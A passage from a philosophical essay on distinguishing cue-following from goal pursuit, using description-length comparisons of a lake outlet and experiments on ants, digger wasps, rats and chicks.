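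- our language has 16 basic words, so each word costs 4 bits, and each number costs 8 bits;
- a hydrologist records the outflow once a day for 100 days, choosing from 32 possible values, so each record costs 5 bits;
- the rule gives every outflow exactly;
- the facts about the surroundings, including the daily level and inflow, cost nothing;
- the word "choose" includes all the work of finding out which action would serve a goal.

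Without any description, the record takes 500 bits. The rule is to subtract the height of the sill on the hydrologist's gauge from the gauge reading and multiply by k, where k and the sill height are parameters. Writing the rule takes three words, two more words to mark that a number follows, and the two numbers. Nothing else remains to record, so the total is 36 bits.

"Choose an outflow that keeps the reading between these two numbers" also takes 36 bits, but it predicts very little. If the water stands at 0.75 m and the inflow is 1.5 m³/s, the lake could release anything from nothing to 3.1 m³/s for a whole day, and the level would still be between 0.61 m and 0.88 m. Even if the goal ruled out half of the possible outflows every day, and never the true one, each record would take 4 bits, and the total would be 436 bits.

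Using both descriptions together would take 72 bits, because the goal adds 36 bits to the rule and saves none. This gives a more exact sense to Bennett's complaint that such a goal adds nothing to the explanation. The rule for the lake with the second notch needs about 44 more bits, for a total of about 80, which is still far below 436.

Attributing a goal to the lucky lake with the glacier isn't justified either. If each of ten dangers had an even chance of turning out well, recording that all ten did takes 10 bits. Stating even a three-word goal such as "choose wildlife's survival" takes 12 bits.

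### The animal in bits

Suppose an animal responds to each of 64 kinds of clue with one of eight movements. A table of its responses needs 3 bits for each clue, plus a 4-bit word for the instruction to use the table, for a total of 196 bits.

We can write the goal "choose what gets food" with three basic words, which takes 12 bits. The animal sometimes makes mistakes, so we need another 6 bits for the number of exceptions. Each exception takes 6 bits for the clue and 3 for the movement. With six mistakes, the total is 72 bits, much less than the table. The goal remains the shorter description until the animal has made 20 mistakes.

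If the animal made no mistakes, describing its behavior by a goal would be shorter than listing the mechanisms with as few as five kinds of clue. Bennett readily accepts a goal whose pattern involves thousands of mechanisms, but this calculation doesn't require so many. The threshold depends on the description lengths we chose.

It also depends on not counting the facts about the surroundings as part of the description. To use the goal, we have to know which movement gets food after each clue. Counting this information would add 192 bits, so the goal would take 264 bits and the table only 196. We leave it out because we can learn it without watching the animal, by looking at which bushes have fruit, whereas we can fill in the table only by seeing what the animal does. I think most field biologists would agree that this is a good reason, but it depends on what we want descriptions for and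 doesn't follow from the bit counts alone.

### A different language

The number of bits each word takes also matters. Suppose our language had no words for subtraction and multiplication, and explaining them added 500 bits to the lake's rule. Suppose it also had no word for food, and listing everything the animal eats added 300 bits to the goal.

| Description | Original language | Changed language |
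|---|---|---|
| Lake: rule, 100 days | 36 | 536 |
| Lake: goal, 100 days | 436 | 436 |
| Animal: table, 64 clues | 196 | 196 |
| Animal: goal, 64 clues | 72 | 372 |

Both verdicts are now reversed, but for the lake the reversal is temporary. Each further day adds 4 bits to the goal's total and nothing to the rule's, so the two are equal after 125 days, and after that the rule's total is always lower. A change of language adds only a fixed number of bits, and a description that predicts better eventually saves more than that.

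Watching the animal for longer doesn't change the comparison if it meets only the same 64 clues, because neither description gets longer. Each new kind of clue adds 3 bits to the table, so the table becomes as long as the goal description only if the animal meets about sixty new kinds and keeps getting food. The choice of language matters most when two descriptions make exactly the same predictions, as with the thermostat, because then no evidence can outweigh it.

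We might try to settle on one correct language. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), the philosopher David Lewis proposed comparing the simplicity of theories only in a language whose basic words stand for perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge. The definition of "food" would be very long in such a language, but so would those of "dig" and "the smell of worms", so the table would get longer too. The lake's rule would be easier to state, since height and flow are closer to basic physics. Another option is to prefer words that shorten many descriptions. Subtraction helps describe every lake and almost everything else, and "food" helps describe every animal, which favours the original word lengths.

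Orseau and colleagues also point out that if devices include every possible computer program, one of them will contain a general method for working out how to reach goals. Describing an agent as a device then takes a longer description than describing it as an agent, but only by the fixed length of that method. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, but this can make everything look like an agent, since the time agents spend planning isn't penalised. To compensate, they suggest penalising agents by doubling the goal's length when calculating its weight, though we can't tell from the behaviour whether doubling is the right amount.

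This difficulty may matter less for the lake than for animals. The shortest program for the lake multiplies a height by a number and includes no planning. But if the shortest program for an animal determines which actions lead to food and then takes them, calling the animal a device is no reason to deny that it has a goal.

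## Tests that separate following a cue from pursuing a goal

If a rule and a goal have made the same predictions so far, we can't decide between them by counting bits. An experimenter can often learn more by arranging a situation in which their predictions differ. In 1983 Bennett proposed a design for such experiments, using an imaginary animal that escapes from leopards.

### The leopard test

Suppose an animal climbs whenever it meets a certain smell. The smell usually comes from leopards, and climbing usually gets the animal away from them. The animal may simply climb when it meets the smell, or it may do whatever will help it avoid a leopard when it has evidence that one is near. Both descriptions fit everything anyone has seen it do.

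Bennett proposes varying the evidence, so that the animal sometimes learns of a leopard without the smell, and varying what it has to do to escape. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | If it follows the smell | If it avoids leopards |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard smell, tall trees nearby | Climbs | Climbs |
| Leopard in plain view but downwind, so no smell | Does nothing | Escapes somehow |
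| Leopard smell, nothing to climb but thin bushes | Climbs a bush | Runs, hides or does something else that works |
| Leopard smell on a rag, no leopard | Climbs | Climbs, at least at first |

Only the tests in the two middle rows distinguish following a cue from pursuing a goal. The rag test doesn't, because an animal that wants to avoid leopards can also mistake a rag for one.

Bennett would allow the animal several trials, so that it could learn new signs of leopards and new ways of escaping. He thinks it doesn't matter whether the link between the smell and the climbing is innate or learned. He also thinks the observer doesn't have to arrange anything, since leopards will sometimes turn up downwind anyway.

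When a simple stimulus-response rule fails to explain a behaviour, a more complex one may still explain it. Bennett (1988), in *Thoughtful Brutes*, describes a case from the laboratory of Peter Marler, who studied the alarm calls of cockerels. A cockerel that saw an apparent predator was most likely to call if a female of its own species was in the next cage, less likely if its neighbour was a male, and almost never called if the next cage was empty or held a bird of another species. So the call is not a simple reflex to predators. But Bennett asked Marler whether the cockerel could see into the next cage at the time, and it could. The call might therefore be a reflex to the sight of the predator combined with the sight of the neighbour.

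Bennett wanted to know what a cockerel would do with only indirect evidence of its neighbour, and whether experience could change what it took as evidence. He guessed that the wiring would be only slightly more complicated. If he was wrong, and the rule needed a new clause for every new kind of evidence, a goal could replace that list of clauses as the explanation.

### Ants and the smell of death

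Harvester ants carry their dead to a refuse pile outside the nest, which looks like an effort to keep the nest clean. Wilson, Durlach and Roth (1958), in *Chemical Releasers of Necrophoric Behavior in Ants*, tested whether a smell alone triggers this behavior. They soaked a 6 mm square of filter paper in an extract of ant corpses and put it near the nest entrance with five clean squares. In all three trials, the first workers to meet the treated square picked it up within five minutes and took it to the refuse pile. Workers did the same with treated seeds, which they would normally have stored or ignored.

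On three occasions Wilson and colleagues put the extract on live workers. The treated ants were walking about, but other workers carried them off as well. The treated ants came straight back, and the others carried them out again, repeatedly, for an hour or two.

The live ants had the whole extract on them, though people often retell this as an experiment with oleic acid, a fatty acid that builds up in dead insects. Wilson and colleagues tested pure oleic acid only on paper squares and other small neutral objects, which the ants always treated as corpses. No other pure substance the researchers tried had this effect.

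The live ants made the experiment famous, but they are rather like the leopard smell on a rag, because an ant that wanted a clean nest might mistake a live nest-mate for a dead one. The workers' behaviour counts against this reading, since they had plenty of evidence that the ant was alive and it made no difference to them.

A less famous part of the experiment corresponds to the leopard without the smell. Wilson and colleagues soaked three corpses in acetone for one to three weeks to remove the chemicals, then dried them. The workers licked and chewed these corpses rather than taking them straight to the refuse pile, and quickly carried one into the nest. When the experimenters put extract back on one of the bodies, the same workers took it directly to the refuse pile. Ants carried the other two away from the nest only after forty minutes or longer. If the ants' aim was to remove dead nest-mates,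 they should have carried these bodies off as promptly as any others. The result is arguably weaker evidence against an aim of keeping the nest clean, since a corpse is probably quite hygienic after three weeks in acetone.

The rule about oleic acid does not always hold either. In *Dependence of Necrophoric Response to Oleic Acid on Social Context*, Gordon (1983) tested four colonies of the same species, each with about 350 to 650 workers. In each of 22 trials she put out five papers with oleic acid and five clean ones. The ants took 45 per cent of the treated papers to the refuse pile and 49 per cent into the nest, and left 6 per cent where they were.

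Where the ants took the treated papers depended on what the ants outside the nest were doing. They usually carried the papers to the refuse pile when many ants were working there or maintaining the nest, and into the nest when many were feeding or standing in groups. Gordon suggests that where a paper ends up depends on which ant finds it, since a forager will probably treat it as food and an ant clearing refuse will treat it as refuse.

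She also put oleic acid on live ants. She had chilled 15 of them first, as Wilson suggested, and their nest-mates carried two of these to the refuse pile. The rest revived, and their nest-mates left them alone after a brief inspection. They carried out none of the nine she hadn't chilled. She used the pure acid and not the extract, so this was not an exact repetition, but it counts against the usual version of the story.

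This doesn't support the view that the ants were trying to keep the nest clean, because that goal gives them no reason to carry papers that smell of corpses into the nest. A rule that also depends on the ant's current task explains the behavior better. The failure of a simple rule is evidence for a goal only if the goal predicts what happened instead.

*Phobic responses of bull ants (Myrmecia midas) to odours*, a recent study, also suggests that the setting matters. When experimenters laid oils containing such fatty acids across a foraging route, some ants made a detour and others walked straight over. Tea tree and lavender oil, which have nothing to do with death, disturbed them more.

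*Linoleic acid as corpse recognition signal in a social aphid* (Shibao, Kutsukake and colleagues, 2022) compares living and dead insects more directly. These aphids live inside a growth on a tree, and a caste of soldiers pushes out waste and corpses. The experimenters put 10 nanograms of linoleic acid, another fatty acid that appears after death, on live aphids and freshly killed ones. They placed ten aphids at a time among 100 soldiers, watched for half an hour, and ran each treatment four times. The soldiers actively pushed the treated corpses but seldom pushed the treated live aphids.

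A rule based only on the chemical fails here, and the soldiers behave as a goal of removing corpses would predict. But the rule "push what smells of linoleic acid and keeps still" predicts the same behaviour. The soldiers also push glass beads coated with the acid, which fits that rule, though a soldier looking for corpses might mistake a bead for one. Shibao and colleagues think that movement probably suppresses the pushing. One could test this by pulling a treated corpse along on a hair. If the soldiers left it alone, they would be using two cues, which is still much less variety than Bennett wants.

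Chappell (2005), in *What Behaviour is About*, would credit ants with a concept of death, or something close to it, if they became suspicious of oleic acid after experimenters had put it on their live nest-mates, and began to look for other signs of death before removing anything. The ants that carried live workers out for an hour or two showed no sign of such suspicion. However, Wilson and colleagues don't report which workers did the carrying, so each may have been fooled only once.

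### The wasp at her burrow

The digger wasp *Sphex* is an even more popular example of mindless behaviour. A female brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch it. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the version that Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made well known, she repeats this for as long as someone keeps moving the cricket.

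In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traces the observation to the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre in 1879. The last experimental study he could find dates from 1985. He calls the anecdote "questionable" because its message is much clearer than the results behind it.

In Fabre's own experiments, the wasps didn't always keep repeating the inspection. He moved one wasp's cricket about forty times, and she inspected the burrow every time. But when he tried the same thing at another colony, the wasps stopped inspecting after two or three rounds and pulled their crickets straight in.

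I doubt that even forty repetitions would tell us much. The experimenter changes only where the cricket is, and it isn't obvious how a wasp that wanted a safe burrow should respond. An inspection takes a few seconds, and a parasite that slips in while she is retrieving the cricket could kill her young, so she might do well to look again. Changing what she finds inside, for example by blocking the tunnel with a pebble, would be a more useful test. If she came out and still tried to drag the cricket in, the inspection would not be guiding what she did next.

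The wasps that stopped inspecting had apparently learned something, but learning is only weak evidence of a goal. Bennett makes this point about vervet monkeys. Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney played recordings of one monkey's alarm calls when there was no danger. After a few recordings, the other monkeys stopped responding to that monkey's calls. Some people concluded that the monkeys thought the caller was a liar. Bennett thinks the result shows only that they dropped a response that had stopped working, as almost any animal does.

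### Rats and food that has gone bad

A better test changes how much the animal wants the result and leaves everything else unchanged. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did this in "Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation" (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. Then, with no lever available, they used lithium chloride to make some rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for, and other rats ill after eating the free ones. This gave the rats a lasting dislike of whichever pellets they had just eaten.

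Afterwards the rats had the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing. Rats pressed less if they had come to dislike the pellets they had worked for than if they had come to dislike the free ones.

If the rats had learned only a link between the lever and the movement, strengthened by food during training, both groups should have pressed equally, because they had the same training and the lever looked the same as before. Neither group had ever felt ill after pressing the lever, and because the test delivered no pellets, the rats couldn't discover during it that pressing brought something nasty. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference either, since both groups had been ill. The simplest explanation is that the rats had learned which pellets the lever delivered, and those that no longer wanted the pellets pressed less.

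Adams (1982) found that whether a rat presses a lever to get food depends on how long its training lasts. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing much as before. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit. An observer could not tell the two kinds of pressing apart during training, because the movement is the same.

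This effect of long training has been hard to find in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which more practice did not make people less sensitive to a drop in the value of the reward they were working for. These results cast doubt on how easily habits form in the laboratory, but not on the original finding that rats can act on the value of a result.

In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson turned this kind of experiment into a criterion. They proposed that an action is goal-directed only if it depends on both a desire for its result and a belief that the action causes that result. Making the food unpleasant tests for the desire, but testing for the belief requires changing what the action does.

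Wayne Hershberger (1986) tested chicks with a moving food bowl. When a chick walked towards the bowl, it moved away twice as fast, and when the chick walked away, it followed twice as fast, so the chick had to walk away from the food to eat. The chicks kept chasing the bowl. By this criterion, walking towards food was not a goal-directed action for them, even though it normally gets them fed.

That conclusion seems too strong. A chick might want the food but be unable to shake off the belief that walking towards things brings them closer. People who try to ride a bicycle with reversed steering fall off repeatedly, even though they want to stay on. Failing the test shows that the behaviour doesn't adjust to this change, which can happen for more than one reason.

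The same caution applies to tests of desire. In 1991 Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found that rats that had been ill just once after eating the pellets pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the pellets again before the test. Until they tasted them again, the rats apparently hadn't discovered that they disliked them. An animal may therefore fail the test because it doesn't yet know that the result has lost its value.

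### What the rats mean for the rival accounts

The lever experiment favours the view that a system's present organisation can give it a purpose. Walsh required a system's behaviour to vary with its goal, and the rats' lever pressing changed when the experimenters changed what the rats wanted.

The result is more awkward for Bennett. One lever prompts one movement, which sounds like his animal that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a chemical, and he denied that such behaviour supports talk of wants. Yet the rat passes a demanding test. Bennett could reply that we have described its inputs too narrowly. Rats also press less when they have just eaten their fill of the same food. Being full and having been poisoned are physically very different, but both make the pellets less worth having. If many such changes reduced pressing, the behaviour would meet his unity condition. The original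 experiment tested only one of them, so it is evidence of a goal on Heyes and Dickinson's criterion but not yet on Bennett's.

Wright's formula has trouble with the overtrained rats. Both they and the rats with less training press the lever because pressing it brought them food, so the formula implies that both groups press for the sake of food. But only the rats with less training stop when they no longer want the food. Someone who accepts the formula can say that a habit, like a heart, can have a purpose without being something the rat does on purpose. This seems reasonable, but it means that "for the sake of" covers both having a purpose and being done on purpose, which experiments can separate.

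### Running the tests on a lake

We could run a version of the ant experiment on the lake. Suppose engineers wall off a small pool around the outlet and use pumps to set its water level. With the main lake at 0.5 m and the pool at 1 m, the sill releases 2 m³/s, although the nests are dry and in no danger. This is like the live ant with extract on it. With the main lake at 1.3 m and the pool at 0.5 m, the sill releases only 1 m³/s, although the nests are under water. This is like the corpse without the smell. In both cases the spill depends on the water level at the sill, not on the state of the nests.

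Half of the leopard test can't be applied to the lake, because the sill can only spill. The drought came closest to a situation that calls for a different movement, and the lake did what it always does.

Repeating the same disturbance, as Fabre did with the cricket, would not show whether the lake was following a rule or pursuing a goal. If forty identical storms raised the lake from the same level, it would recover in the same way after each one. The spill rule predicts this, but a lake that wanted to protect its nests might do the same, since the same response would be right each time.

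Replacing the wildlife with species that need deeper water comes close to devaluation, because it changes which level is worth having. The lake's behaviour stays the same. But this replacement changes what is good for the animals, whereas Adams and Dickinson changed what the rat itself wanted, by making it ill. There is no corresponding step for a lake, because we can't give it a bad experience of dry nests.

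The lake therefore doesn't fail this test in the way that an overtrained rat does. We know what passing would look like for the rat, and we can suggest reasons why it failed, such as habit or not having tasted the food again. No such explanation applies to the lake, because nothing it could learn would alter the sill. That is a stronger reason to deny that the lake has the goal than a failed experiment would be. But we know this from how the outlet works, and the experiment adds very little.

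### When the purpose belongs to something else

An ant that fails the leopard test may still be doing something that has a purpose. Chappell argues that removing corpses serves hygiene, but that this purpose comes from natural selection and the ant has no idea of it. He suggests that if oleic acid had not been a reliable sign of death, ants would probably have evolved to respond to some other sign.

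Argentine ants give this suggestion some support. Choe, Millar and Rust (2009), in *Chemical signals associated with life inhibit necrophoresis in Argentine ants*, found that living workers carry two compounds on their surface that disappear within about an hour of death. The loss of these compounds prompts other workers to remove the body. Fatty acids would signal death more slowly, since in the ants studied in *Social organization of necrophoresis*, a corpse takes 24 hours to become rich in oleic and linoleic acid.

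Both kinds of ant remove their dead, but no single chemical rule covers them both. A generalisation about corpses therefore works for comparing species, even though it fails for the individual harvester ant. The comparison has limits. *Managing the risks and rewards of death in eusocial insects* describes reliance on the same fatty acids as widespread among insects, and cues like those of the Argentine ant as probably peculiar to certain groups.

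The two claims need different experiments. To find out whether an ant is pursuing hygiene, we can change the evidence in front of it and watch what it does for an afternoon. To find out whether selection maintains the behaviour because it is hygienic, we would have to change the benefit over many generations, for instance by keeping colonies where corpses carried no disease, and see whether the ants gradually became less thorough.

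We can apply the same tests to the lake with a sluice and the lake with a beaver dam. If we told the warden that the birds had left for good, she would probably stop adjusting the boards. This devaluation test would show that the purpose was hers. The answer is less clear for beavers. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson found that beavers would pile material against a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, so an individual beaver may be following a sound at least part of the time. The dam could still be for deepening the pond, because earlier beavers that built this way were safer. Neither experiment can be run on the natural sill, because it has no warden to tell about the birds and no descendants to change over generations.
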